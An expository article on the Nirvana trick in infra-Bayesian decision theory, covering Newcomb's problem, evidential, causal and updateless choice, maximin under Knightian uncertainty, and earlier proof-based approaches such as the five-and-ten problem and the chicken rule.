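# The Nirvana trick in decision theory and its history

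## Predictors, worst-case choice and why they conflict

The Nirvana trick is a method in decision theory, the study of how an agent with goals should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. It is meant for agents whose choices someone else has predicted. The agent imagines that it would receive an enormous or infinite reward if the prediction turned out false, then picks the course of action with the best worst case. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, made the trick part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice they published in 2020.

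Without the imagined reward, an agent that plans for the worst case does badly against a predictor, as Newcomb's problem shows.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1 unit of money and an opaque box that holds either 100 units or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a predictor forecast the choice and put 100 units in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change the box's contents.

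In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right on all 100 occasions observed so far. Writers on the Nirvana trick have kept the name. Yudkowsky's boxes hold $1,000 and $1,000,000. The smaller sums used here simplify the arithmetic and shift one threshold slightly.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
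|---|---|---|
| One-box | 100 | 0 |
| Two-box | 101 | 1 |

Nozick thought two incompatible arguments about Newcomb's problem both looked valid, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates them. The first favours one-boxing. Omega has most likely predicted the agent's choice correctly, so an agent that takes both boxes most likely finds the opaque box empty and leaves with 1, while an agent that takes only the opaque box most likely leaves with 100. The second favours two-boxing. Omega has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking both boxes yields exactly 1 more in either case, 101 rather than 100 if the box is full and 1 rather than 0 if it is empty.

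According to *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), one-boxers and two-boxers differ over what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. They need not disagree about any physical fact. Two-boxers vary only the choice and hold the prediction fixed, since it lies in the past. One-boxers let the prediction vary too, because they think Omega would have foreseen the other choice if the agent had made it.

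### Evidential, causal and updateless choice

Decision theorists have turned these intuitions into general rules. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its act as evidence about the world. For each act, it averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that act, and it takes the act with the highest average. This is Richard Jeffrey's rule. *metatickles and ratificationism* stresses that these conditional probabilities measure what an act indicates, which need not match what it causes. If Omega is right with probability p whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has an expected value of 100p and two-boxing 1 + 100(1 − p), so the rule favors one-boxing when p exceeds 0.505. With the 99% accuracy that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) assumes, the values are 99 and 2.

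Under causal decision theory, the agent counts only what its act would bring about. It assigns some probability q to the opaque box already being full, and uses the same q for both acts because neither act changes what is in the box. One-boxing is worth 100q and two-boxing 100q + 1, so the agent takes both boxes however good Omega's record is. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) draws the same contrast for the original dollar amounts, where evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing once Omega's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, while causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at any accuracy.

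In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a policy rather than individual acts. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations, and the agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, so it compares only two policies. Against an accurate Omega, one-boxing earns 100 and two-boxing earns 1, so the updateless agent one-boxes. Under functional decision theory, which Kosoy treats as another name for the updateless view, the agent also one-boxes.

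Evidential and updateless agents can choose differently once they have something to observe. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the coin lands heads, evidential and causal agents both refuse, because paying now costs $100 and earns nothing in the branch they are in. The updateless agent pays, because before the flip a policy of paying had an expected value of $499,950 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100), compared with zero for refusing. Kosoy objects that followers of the older theories would gladly commit in advance to paying, but the theories give them no way to do so. She also says that nobody had fully defined UDT mathematically before infra-Bayesianism, which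 is a claim about the importance of her own work.

*When to take one box, when to take two* leaves perfect predictors aside, on the ground that it is hard to see how one could exist. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think a predictor certain to be right makes for a different problem, and that this common intuition comes from a known cognitive illusion. The evidential and causal calculations above do give the same answers whether Omega is 99% or 100% accurate. However, the simplest form of the Nirvana trick assumes an Omega that never errs, so perfect prediction will need more attention here than most philosophers have wanted to give it.

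### Choosing without probabilities

The evidential agent needed a value for p, and the causal agent needed a value for q. Sometimes an agent has no good basis for assigning either. Uncertainty that cannot be given probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

One way to represent Knightian uncertainty is to replace a single probability distribution with a set of them. An ordinary Bayesian agent (one that puts a probability on everything and revises it as evidence comes in) gives an event a single probability, say 0.4. An agent with Knightian uncertainty might instead hold an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.45 in Kosoy's example. In richer settings the interval becomes a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Such a set can express a belief about one part of the world and leave the rest unconstrained. For example,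 the belief that every odd-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0 corresponds to the set of all distributions on which those bits are certain to be 0, with no restriction on the even-numbered bits. Averaging the members into one distribution would add a restriction, since the average gives definite probabilities for the even-numbered bits too.

An agent that holds a set needs a rule for acting on it. Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, adopts maximin: for each policy, find the lowest expected utility that any environment in the set would give it, and choose the policy for which this lowest figure is highest. In symbols, with π for a policy, E for the set of environments and U for utility, the agent picks the π that maximises

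min over e in E of the expected value of U when π meets e.

"Murphy" is the name for an imagined opponent who reads the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment for that policy from those the agent considers possible. Murphy chooses among probability distributions but does not control which outcome is drawn from the one he chooses, so the agent still averages over outcomes wherever it has probabilities.

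A maximin agent with the same interval, 0.3 to 0.45, can buy or sell, for 0.35, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If it buys, Murphy sets the probability at 0.3 and the expected loss is 0.05. If it sells, Murphy sets it at 0.45 and the expected loss is 0.10. The agent therefore does neither. A Bayesian agent with a probability of 0.4 buys, expecting to gain 0.05.

An infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, each of them a set of possible worlds, and a prior probability for each hypothesis. If a set describes a real regularity, the agent can learn and exploit it, and it assumes the worst only about what that hypothesis leaves open. This keeps the agent from being paralyzed, as it would be if it used a single set containing every conceivable world, because Murphy could then always find a catastrophe. The worst case is also a lower bound, and as Diffractor points out, an agent whose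 environment is not in fact hostile will do better than the figure it planned on.

### Worlds too complex to be hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel's main reason for giving up ordinary probabilities is that Bayesian learning has its usual guarantees only if the true environment is among the learner's initial hypotheses. Learning theorists call this the realizable setting. In the non-realizable setting, where the true environment is not among those hypotheses, the learner's predictions may never become accurate.

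Brittany Gelb, whose introduction to infra-Bayesianism Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own, illustrates this with coin flips in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. A learner assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. It therefore puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the coin really alternates between heads and tails, the assumption is false, but the learner ends up near 1/2, a tolerable approximation. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the learner does much worse. After 15 flips it has seen 10 tails and puts the probability of another at 11/17, about 0.65, but the next 16 flips are all heads. At the end of every run, the learner again favours the side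 that has just come up, and its errors last longer each time.

A cleverer list of hypotheses would include the doubling pattern, but Gelb and Kosoy argue that no list a learner can use will include the real world. A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so none of them can require more computation than the learner has, and a world that contains the learner along with much else requires more. Kosoy calls this restriction the Bayesian's "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". This argument is stronger than the popular one that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, since some programs contain a full description of themselves and a compressed description can be much smaller than the thing it describes. But it also has exceptions. A commenter on Gelb's post imagined a learner that must tell apart two functions on networks, one returning the size of the largest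 group of nodes that are all linked to each other, the other the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can distinguish them by asking about a network of n nodes that are all linked to each other, for which the first function returns n and the second returns 1. Someone replying in the same thread accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

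A world that contains a predictor is a clear case of non-realizability. Suppose Omega has a perfect model of an agent named Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, he would have a perfect model of himself, which the argument about computation rules out. So for Kosoy, coping with predictors is a special case of coping with worlds that are too complex to describe.

Gelb uses a betting game run by Omega to show the losses this can cause. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. Omega poses one of the questions, and Bob may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Bob is a Bayesian with a single distribution over the answers and over which question Omega will pose, and he assumes that his betting does not affect the answers. Whatever his distribution, he considers one of the two bets on the posed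 question at least 50% likely to win, for an expected gain of at least 0.05, so he bets. But Omega knows the answers and how Bob will bet on each question. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega poses a question he gets wrong, so his true expected result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 0.475 per round.

Ingrid, Gelb's infra-Bayesian, holds a set of distributions over how Omega picks the question, containing every one Bob might have held. For any betting plan, the set includes a distribution under which the plan loses on average, while declining yields zero under all of them. Ingrid follows maximin, so she declines and loses nothing to Omega.

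### Plain maximin takes both boxes

Ingrid's caution helped her against Omega in the betting game, but in Newcomb's problem it loses her 99. Suppose she treats the prediction as unknown, so her set contains two environments, one with the opaque box full and one with it empty. Murphy picks the environment with the empty box whatever she does, so she gets 0 if she one-boxes and 1 if she two-boxes. Two-boxing has the better worst case, so she takes both boxes. Omega foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so she receives 1, whereas a one-boxer would have received 100.

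She still two-boxes if she learns more about the box. Suppose she narrows the probability that it is full to a range whose lowest value is q. Her guaranteed expectation is 100q from one-boxing and 100q + 1 from two-boxing. Two-boxing therefore guarantees 1 more whatever the range, even if a full box is nearly certain. The causal theorist makes the same calculation, except that here Murphy supplies the value of q.

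The trouble is that Ingrid has let Murphy choose environments that her policy rules out. An ordinary environment responds to the actions an agent has taken. Newcomb's problem is a policy-dependent environment, because the contents of the box are fixed before the agent acts and depend on what the agent was going to do. Diffractor identifies this dependence as the obstacle to representing such problems as sets of ordinary environments. In the betting game, every environment in Ingrid's set could really occur. Here, the worst case that put her off one-boxing is a one-boxer facing an empty box, which an Omega that makes no mistakes will never produce. The imagined reward is meant to make Murphy unwilling to pick such a false prediction. Because he reads her policy before he picks the environment, her policy can then influence which box she faces.

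## How the trick works in Newcomb's problem

Ingrid took both boxes because Murphy could always meet one-boxing with an empty box. Under the Nirvana trick, she replaces the ordinary payoff for a false prediction with a reward N, which may be very large or infinite. Kosoy calls this imagined outcome Nirvana. Murphy can still leave the box empty when Ingrid one-boxes, but he no longer wants to because she would then receive N.

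### The payoff table with Nirvana

Omega fills the opaque box exactly when it predicts one-boxing, so the columns of the payoff table can represent both the state of the box and Omega's prediction. Ingrid does not change the two cells where the prediction matches the choice, but writes N in the other two.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing (box full) | Omega predicted two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
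| One-box | 100 | N (originally 0) |
| Two-box | N (originally 101) | 1 |

Ingrid still cannot tell which column she is in, so she keeps both environments in her set and applies maximin as before. If she one-boxes, Murphy can give her 100 or N, so her worst case is min(100, N). If she two-boxes, he can give her N or 1, so her worst case is min(1, N). When N is infinite, these worst cases are 100 and 1, so she one-boxes. Omega foresaw this and filled the box, so she leaves with 100 instead of the 1 she got with plain maximin.

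Murphy still picks the column after reading Ingrid's policy. Whether she one-boxes or two-boxes, the worst column for her is now the one where Omega predicted her choice correctly. Murphy wants to hurt her as much as possible, so he always picks that column. Ingrid can therefore reason as if her choice settled what Omega predicted, although her calculation doesn't assume that her choice causes any earlier change to the box.

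The infinite reward gives her no reason to try to fool Omega, because no policy guarantees Nirvana. For each policy, there is a column in which Omega predicted correctly, and Murphy can choose it. As a maximin agent, she gives no weight to a reward that Murphy can withhold.

Ingrid attaches the reward to a false prediction because dropping an environment from her set would exclude a prediction that Omega may have made. Suppose that Omega predicts by running Ingrid's own decision procedure, a fixed function from what she has observed to what she does. The function gives the same output in Omega's run as in the room with the boxes, so it is logically impossible for the prediction and her choice to differ. Omega may still have predicted either one-boxing or two-boxing, and only certain pairs of a prediction and a choice are ruled out. Each pair has its own payoff, so Ingrid can use the payoffs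 to mark the impossible pairs.

Only one of the two replacements has any effect in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who found the box full would have received 101 under the original payoffs, and Murphy would never choose that over 1, so raising it to N changes nothing. The other replacement removes the 0 that had put Ingrid off one-boxing. She replaces both because she wants a recipe she can follow without first finding out which false cell would mislead her.

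### How large the reward must be

N need not be infinite. Here are Ingrid's two worst cases for several values of it:

| N | One-boxing: min(100, N) | Two-boxing: min(1, N) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | One-box |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | One-box |
| 100 or more | 100 | 1 | One-box |

Any N above 1 makes her one-box. But she computes the correct value of one-boxing, 100, only once N reaches 100.

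At N = 50, Ingrid makes the right choice for a bad reason. Murphy would rather give a one-boxer the empty box and a reward of 50 than the full box with its 100, so the worst case she plans around is still a false prediction, which cannot happen. She one-boxes only because 50 is more than the 1 she would get from two-boxing. Any N above 1 is therefore enough to make her one-box, but N must be at least 100 for her to value one-boxing correctly. With the dollar amounts in Yudkowsky's version of the problem, she one-boxes for any N above $1,000 but values one-boxing correctly only if N is at least $1,000,000.

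A wrong value does harm once Ingrid has to weigh the game against something else. Suppose someone offers her 60 for her place. With N = 50, she thinks playing is worth 50, so she sells and ends up with 40 less than she would have made by playing. She keeps her place if N is anything above 60.

The same error can make her choose wrongly when she averages over several hypotheses. Say she gives probability 1/2 to Newcomb's problem and 1/2 to a hypothesis on which nobody predicted anything and two-boxing pays 60 more than one-boxing. She ought to one-box, because one-boxing is really 99 better under the first hypothesis, which outweighs the 60. But with N = 50, she calculates that advantage as only 49, so she takes both boxes.

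### The result for any number of policies

Let u(π, ρ) be the expected payoff when the agent follows policy π and Omega predicted policy ρ. Suppose there are finitely many policies and Omega may predict any of them. We can put these payoffs in a table with a row for each policy the agent might follow and a column for each policy Omega might predict, both in the same order. The cells where the prediction is correct, u(π, π), then lie on the diagonal. The Nirvana trick replaces every cell off the diagonal with N, which gives a new table v.

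The result is that if N is at least as large as every ordinary payoff, maximin over predictions gives the same choice, and the same value, as picking the policy with the largest diagonal payoff:

max over π of (min over ρ of v(π, ρ)) = max over π of u(π, π).

The row for policy π contains u(π, π) once and N everywhere else. N is at least u(π, π), so the policy's worst case is u(π, π), its diagonal payoff. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one with the best diagonal payoff.

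The proof compares N only with payoffs on the diagonal, so 100 was enough in Newcomb's problem even though the original table also contained a 101. For a smaller N, the worst case of policy π is min(u(π, π), N), which gives the two thresholds in general. If a single policy has the highest diagonal payoff, the agent strictly prefers it when N exceeds the second-highest diagonal payoff, and values it correctly when N is at least the highest.

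In Newcomb's problem, an evidential theorist who is certain that Omega is right compares only the two diagonal payoffs, 100 and 1, as an agent using the trick does. The trick differs from evidential decision theory because the rows of the table are whole policies, which matters once the agent has something to observe. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that uses the trick with an infinite N compares the policies of paying and refusing before the coin lands, so it pays. The updateless agent also pays, but the evidential agent does not.

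The proof assumes that every false prediction earns N, which requires that the agent's behaviour can reveal the error. It also assumes that the agent does not randomise in a way Omega cannot foresee. Suppose instead that N is 1,000 and Ingrid may decide by tossing a fair coin whose result Omega cannot foresee. Whichever prediction Murphy picks is false half the time. If he picks one-boxing, she expects (100 + 1,000)/2, or 550. If he picks two-boxing, she expects (1,000 + 1)/2, or 500.5. Tossing the coin seems to guarantee her an expected payoff of at least 500.5, far more than the 100 from one-boxing, even though no payoff in the original game exceeds 101. Kosoy's basic version avoids this by assuming that the agent cannot randomise against Omega.

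### The mirror version

Someone summarising infra-Bayesianism wondered whether worst-case reasoning was essential to it, and asked Kosoy about reversing the trick, so that a false prediction brings a reward of minus infinity and the agent judges each policy by its best case. Kosoy confirmed that the agent would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem. The best case is 100 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, because minus infinity is always the worse outcome. The general proof carries over with the signs reversed, because the diagonal payoff is now the largest entry in its row.

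An agent that judged the original table by its best cases would compare 100 with 101 and take both boxes, even though no two-boxer ever finds the full box that the 101 requires. The mirror version therefore has to remove the 101, but it could leave the 0 in place. The thresholds change too. If a false prediction pays x, one-boxing is worth max(100, x) and two-boxing is worth max(1, x). Any x below 100 then gives both the right choice and the right value, so the best-case version has no counterpart to the range between 1 and 100, where Ingrid chose correctly but got the value wrong.

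The reward for Nirvana has to suit the decision rule. Another participant in the discussion thought the proposal combined minus infinity with worst-case choice, and objected that the agent would then consider every policy equally bad. The objection is correct for that combination, but the questioner had meant best-case choice. Combining plus infinity with best-case choice also leaves the agent unable to rank policies, since any of them might lead to Nirvana.

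Averaging the payoffs does no better. Suppose an agent assigns a fixed probability of 0.9 to the box being full, as a causal theorist might, and writes N = 1,000 in the false cells. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1 = 900.1. The agent takes both boxes, hoping that Omega predicted wrongly. So the new payoffs do not work with every decision rule.

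Both versions lead to one-boxing, so Newcomb's problem alone gives no reason to prefer the pessimistic one. Kosoy prefers it because a maximin agent that learns a true hypothesis does at least as well, in the long run, as the value it computed for that hypothesis. An agent that computes best cases has no such guarantee. The tables above don't show this difference because only Omega's prediction is unspecified in them, whereas most hypotheses leave much more unspecified.

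### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

Kosoy described the trick in a comment thread on a page opened in October 2019, and one commenter there objected that Newcomb's problem already specifies what happens after a false prediction. A one-boxer whom Omega took for a two-boxer gets 0, so anyone who replaces that 0 with infinity may have formalised a different problem.

The objection is serious because the argument for two-boxing depends on the cells that Ingrid overwrites. In the original table, two-boxing yields 1 more than one-boxing in each column. With Nirvana in the table and N above 100, the better choice is whichever one Omega did not predict, so neither choice is better in both columns. A two-boxer could fairly complain that Ingrid has removed the argument without answering it.

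Kosoy's first answer was that the agent should be judged by its behaviour. In a repeated Newcomb's problem with the original payoffs, the agent learns to collect the most that any policy can earn from an accurate Omega, which is 100,000 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 1,000 for a two-boxer. These earnings never include Nirvana because Omega never errs. Kosoy argued that an onlooker would have to concede that the agent acts rationally, whatever it believes about cells that are never reached.

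This should satisfy anyone who judges a decision rule by what its followers earn, but committed two-boxers do not. They already grant that one-boxers leave richer, and they blame Omega for rewarding the wrong choice. Repeating the game also changes the question somewhat. If Omega bases its later predictions on earlier rounds, one-boxing now makes Omega more likely to fill the box in later rounds, so even a causal decision theorist has an ordinary reason to one-box.

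Kosoy's second answer was that counterfactuals have no meaning independent of an observer. From the agent's point of view, it would have reached Nirvana if it had dodged the prediction. From Omega's point of view, an agent that one-boxed after a prediction of two-boxing would get 0 and learn that its beliefs were wrong. From an outsider's point of view, the question of what would follow from an error by Omega is ill-defined, because computing a probability given an event requires dividing by that event's probability, and an error by a perfect predictor has probability zero. Kosoy asks only for some consistency between these points of view. In Newcomb's problem, they can at least agree on the two combinations of prediction and choice that can occur.

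If Kosoy is right, entering 0 in that cell is no more justified than entering N. But two-boxers hold the prediction fixed instead of using a conditional probability, so they conclude that a one-boxer gets 0 from an empty box even where the conditional probability would require dividing by zero. This reply will therefore persuade people who already reject the two-boxers' reading of counterfactuals, but probably few others.

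The appeal to probability zero also fails if Omega can make mistakes. Another commenter objected that an agent who may really see a false prediction has to use the real payoff for it. Kosoy proposed treating a fallible Omega as a perfect predictor plus random noise. The agent expects Nirvana only if the underlying perfect prediction is false, and it uses the ordinary payoffs for errors caused by the noise. Suppose the noise reverses 1% of the predictions. The diagonal payoff for one-boxing becomes 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99, and the one for two-boxing becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2. The evidential theorist got the same figures for a 99% accurate Omega. This seems the best reply to the objection, because the calculation again includes the payoffs of 0 and 101, weighted by how often such errors happen.

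The commenter who had first objected said he could accept Kosoy's view, and offered a story that keeps the original payoffs even for a perfect Omega. In it, a man named Bob (not Gelb's gambler), perhaps the mad scientist who built Omega, will pay a billion dollars to anyone who proves Omega wrong. A one-boxer who finds the opaque box empty still gets 0 from the boxes, but can now collect from Bob. Bob never has to pay, because Omega is never wrong, but his offer changes the worst case for one-boxing. If his prize is P, the worst case is min(100, P) for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the thresholds for P are the same as those for N.

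In this version the huge reward is a real offer, not one Ingrid has to imagine. The drawback is that it adds a character who is not in Newcomb's problem, and his offer would sway some agents who do not reason from the worst case, such as the one above that chose two boxes by averaging. The commenter still found it questionable to suppose that Omega could predict how an agent will randomise, and he still wanted to know why maximin is the right rule. Kosoy answered the question about maximin with her argument from guarantees. She added that there might be a more philosophical defence, comparable to the theorems that support maximising expected utility, but that she did not know of a settled one.

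## How accurate predictors were handled before the trick

Ingrid kept the cases with false predictions in her payoff table and replaced their payoffs with Nirvana. AI-safety researchers who worked on predictors before Kosoy mostly tried to keep such cases out of the agent's reasoning. Some stipulated that the prediction follows the choice, and others had the agent consider only consequences it could prove.

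### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Causal decision theorists often draw a problem as a network whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, they cut the arrows leading into it, set the act directly and follow the arrows leading out. In Newcomb's problem no arrow leads from the act to the box, so changing the act doesn't change the box's contents.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) extended these networks to include the outputs of abstract computations, and treated the agent's decision as one such output. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent's decision procedure, arrows lead from the procedure's output to both Omega's forecast and the agent's action. Setting the output therefore changes both, so the agent expects 100 from one-boxing and 1 from two-boxing.

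*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) reports that Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, reached the same idea independently. The paper illustrates it with two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner treats its twin's move as fixed, like the contents of the box, so it gains 1 by defecting whatever that move is. Its twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. An updateless reasoner recognises that one algorithm determines both moves, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

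*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) developed the approach further under that name, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. A functional decision theorist asks which output of the agent's decision function, everywhere that function is computed, would lead to the best outcome.

### Supposing the impossible

A deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If the agent's function returns one-boxing, then "the function returns two-boxing" is mathematically false, like "7 is even". Yet the agent has to work out what would follow if it were true. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible, and writers on these decision theories often use the term "logical counterfactual".

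Classical logic doesn't help here, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If we assume that the function returned something it does not return, we can derive both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Some counterpossibles seem to have sensible answers. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of what would happen to internet cryptography if P equalled NP (roughly, if every puzzle whose solution is easy to check were also easy to solve). It seems right to say that the cryptography would fail, even if someone later proves that P and NP differ. But they knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that a decision theory could use.

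They saw two obstacles to using networks for this. The first was building the network, which requires recognising the agent's algorithm even when Omega runs it in another programming language or in a scrambled form. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the network also has to separate the algorithm from the source of randomness. The second was that, even with a finished network, nobody had a rule for how a change to one algorithm's output should alter the others. For example, if Omega relies on a rough model of the agent instead of running its code, it is unclear how much of Omega's forecast should change.

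The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised related objections after refereeing a paper on functional decision theory for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) pointed out that mathematicians already reason from impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction, and that they accept whatever follows. By that standard, if the theory recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square. He also doubted that an agent's probabilities could remain coherent under the supposition. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. It is also unclear whether supposing that the function returns a different answer in one problem leaves its answers to other problems the same. If it doesn't, the agent may choose an act in one problem because of the benefits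 of a different act in another.

Schwarz wondered why the agent could not simply suppose that it is the kind of agent that one-boxes, which is an ordinary supposition because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the impossible supposition because they wanted to vary the function itself, and they left open how to do so. *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise acknowledges that fully specifying the theory, in any formulation its authors knew of, requires an account of logical counterfactuals.

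This gap causes little trouble in the textbook Newcomb's problem, where we are already told that Omega's forecast and the agent's choice come from the same function. It matters when the agent has only a description of the world and must work out what depends on its choice. Kosoy later claimed that her approach does not need objective counterfactuals.

### The five-and-ten problem

Another approach uses proofs instead of counterfactuals. Vladimir Slepnev modelled the world as a computer program U that returns a utility, and the agent as a program A inside it that knows the code of both. For each action a, the agent looks for a proof that "if A returns a, then U returns u" for some utility u, and then takes the action with the highest u. Nobody has to locate Omega's copy of the agent in advance, because a proof about U covers any copies inside it.

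The weakness comes from how formal logic treats "if". The statement "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. So an agent that can prove it will not take an action can also prove that the action would lead to any utility at all.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can trap an agent in a world where it may take either 5 or 10, and receives exactly what it takes. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. It goes as follows:

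1. The agent can prove from the code of U that taking 5 yields 5.
2. Suppose there is a proof that it takes 5. Then there is a proof that it does not take 10, and so a proof that if it takes 10, it gets 0.
3. If the agent finds that last proof before the one showing that 10 yields 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
4. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5".
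5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes 5. Since Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent does take 5.

The argument works only if the agent knows enough about the order of its own search to show that the proof with 0 will come first. Otherwise one could swap 5 and 10 and prove the opposite result.

"If the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true in formal logic because the agent never takes 10, but it is a disastrous guide to action. Checking the proof for errors would not help. According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out the danger. In that post's example, an agent receives a proof from a malicious program and checks it before acting on it. The proof passes the check, and the agent makes its conclusion true by acting on it.

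Slepnev had earlier limited the length of the proofs the agent could consider, but he disliked this remedy because the right limit was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the program for the world. A commenter suggested giving every action a small chance of happening at random, so that none would be impossible. Slepnev answered that the agent's copies would then have to make the same random slips. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that intends to two-box might one-box only through a slip that Omega's copy does not share. It would then find the box empty, and one-boxing would look worthless.

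### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov's solution was for the agent to defy any proof about what it will not do. He put it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built the rule into an agent with access to an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof. The agent uses a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, and proceeds in three steps:

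1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.
2. Otherwise, for each action, the agent finds a utility that S proves would follow from it. If it can't find one for some action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest utility.

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, U fills the opaque box with $1,000,000 if A returns one-boxing, and calls A again to find out which boxes the agent takes. From this code, S proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing yields $42. The agent cannot receive both amounts, so S would prove that the agent does not one-box. Step 1 would then make the agent one-box, so S would have proved something false. If S proves only truths, this cannot happen, so the agent compares only the two correct figures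 and one-boxes.

The same argument removes the false conditional from the five-and-ten problem, because a proof that the agent does not take 10 would make it take 10. The agent never acts on step 1. A stronger system that can establish that S proves only truths can still prove that the agent one-boxes, although S itself cannot.

This ignorance causes a problem when other parties rely on proofs. An Omega that filled the box only after proving in S that the agent one-boxes would never fill it. Slepnev also said he had no good answer for games between different programs, or for games in which identical programs receive different payoffs.

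Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He was also unsure whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also harder to use with probabilities. An agent that evaluates an action of probability zero has to divide by zero, and a promise to take any such action may raise its probability only to something infinitely small.

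*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number before choosing it. A brain scan might let the agent prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. Since choosing 10 would require picturing 10, the agent could then derive any conclusion by assuming that it chooses 10. The same could happen with a proof about what Omega predicted. I don't think this defeats Slepnev's agent. If S proves that the agent will not picture 10, and that choosing 10 requires picturing it, then S also proves that the agent will not choose 10, so step 1 applies. The objection is stronger against agents that stop looking for such proofs too early.

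An agent without the imaginary device has to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023), whose author rediscovered the rule, has the agent search through proofs in order of length. If arithmetic is consistent and the shortest proof of what an action yields has length n, any proof that the agent avoids the action must be longer than n. Otherwise the agent would have found that proof and taken the action. The post also gives a half-joking version for people, in which anyone who concludes while deliberating that they would never scream in public has to scream.

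### Defiance and imagined reward

Nesov's rule and the Nirvana trick both attach a consequence to a failed forecast so that the forecast cannot fail. Nesov's agent would falsify the forecast by acting against it, but a system that proves only truths cannot make a forecast that the agent would falsify. The agent therefore never has to act against a forecast, just as Ingrid never reaches Nirvana.

But the chicken rule also eliminates true forecasts. If S proved that the agent one-boxes, it would also prove that the agent does not two-box, and the agent would then two-box. S therefore cannot prove which action the agent will take. The Nirvana trick leaves correct predictions in place and makes Murphy choose among them. In Slepnev's model, Omega is accurate because U calls the same program twice, and the chicken rule only stops the agent from misjudging what follows from each action. Ingrid's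 environments allow Omega to predict anything, so she needs the reward to rule out wrong predictions.

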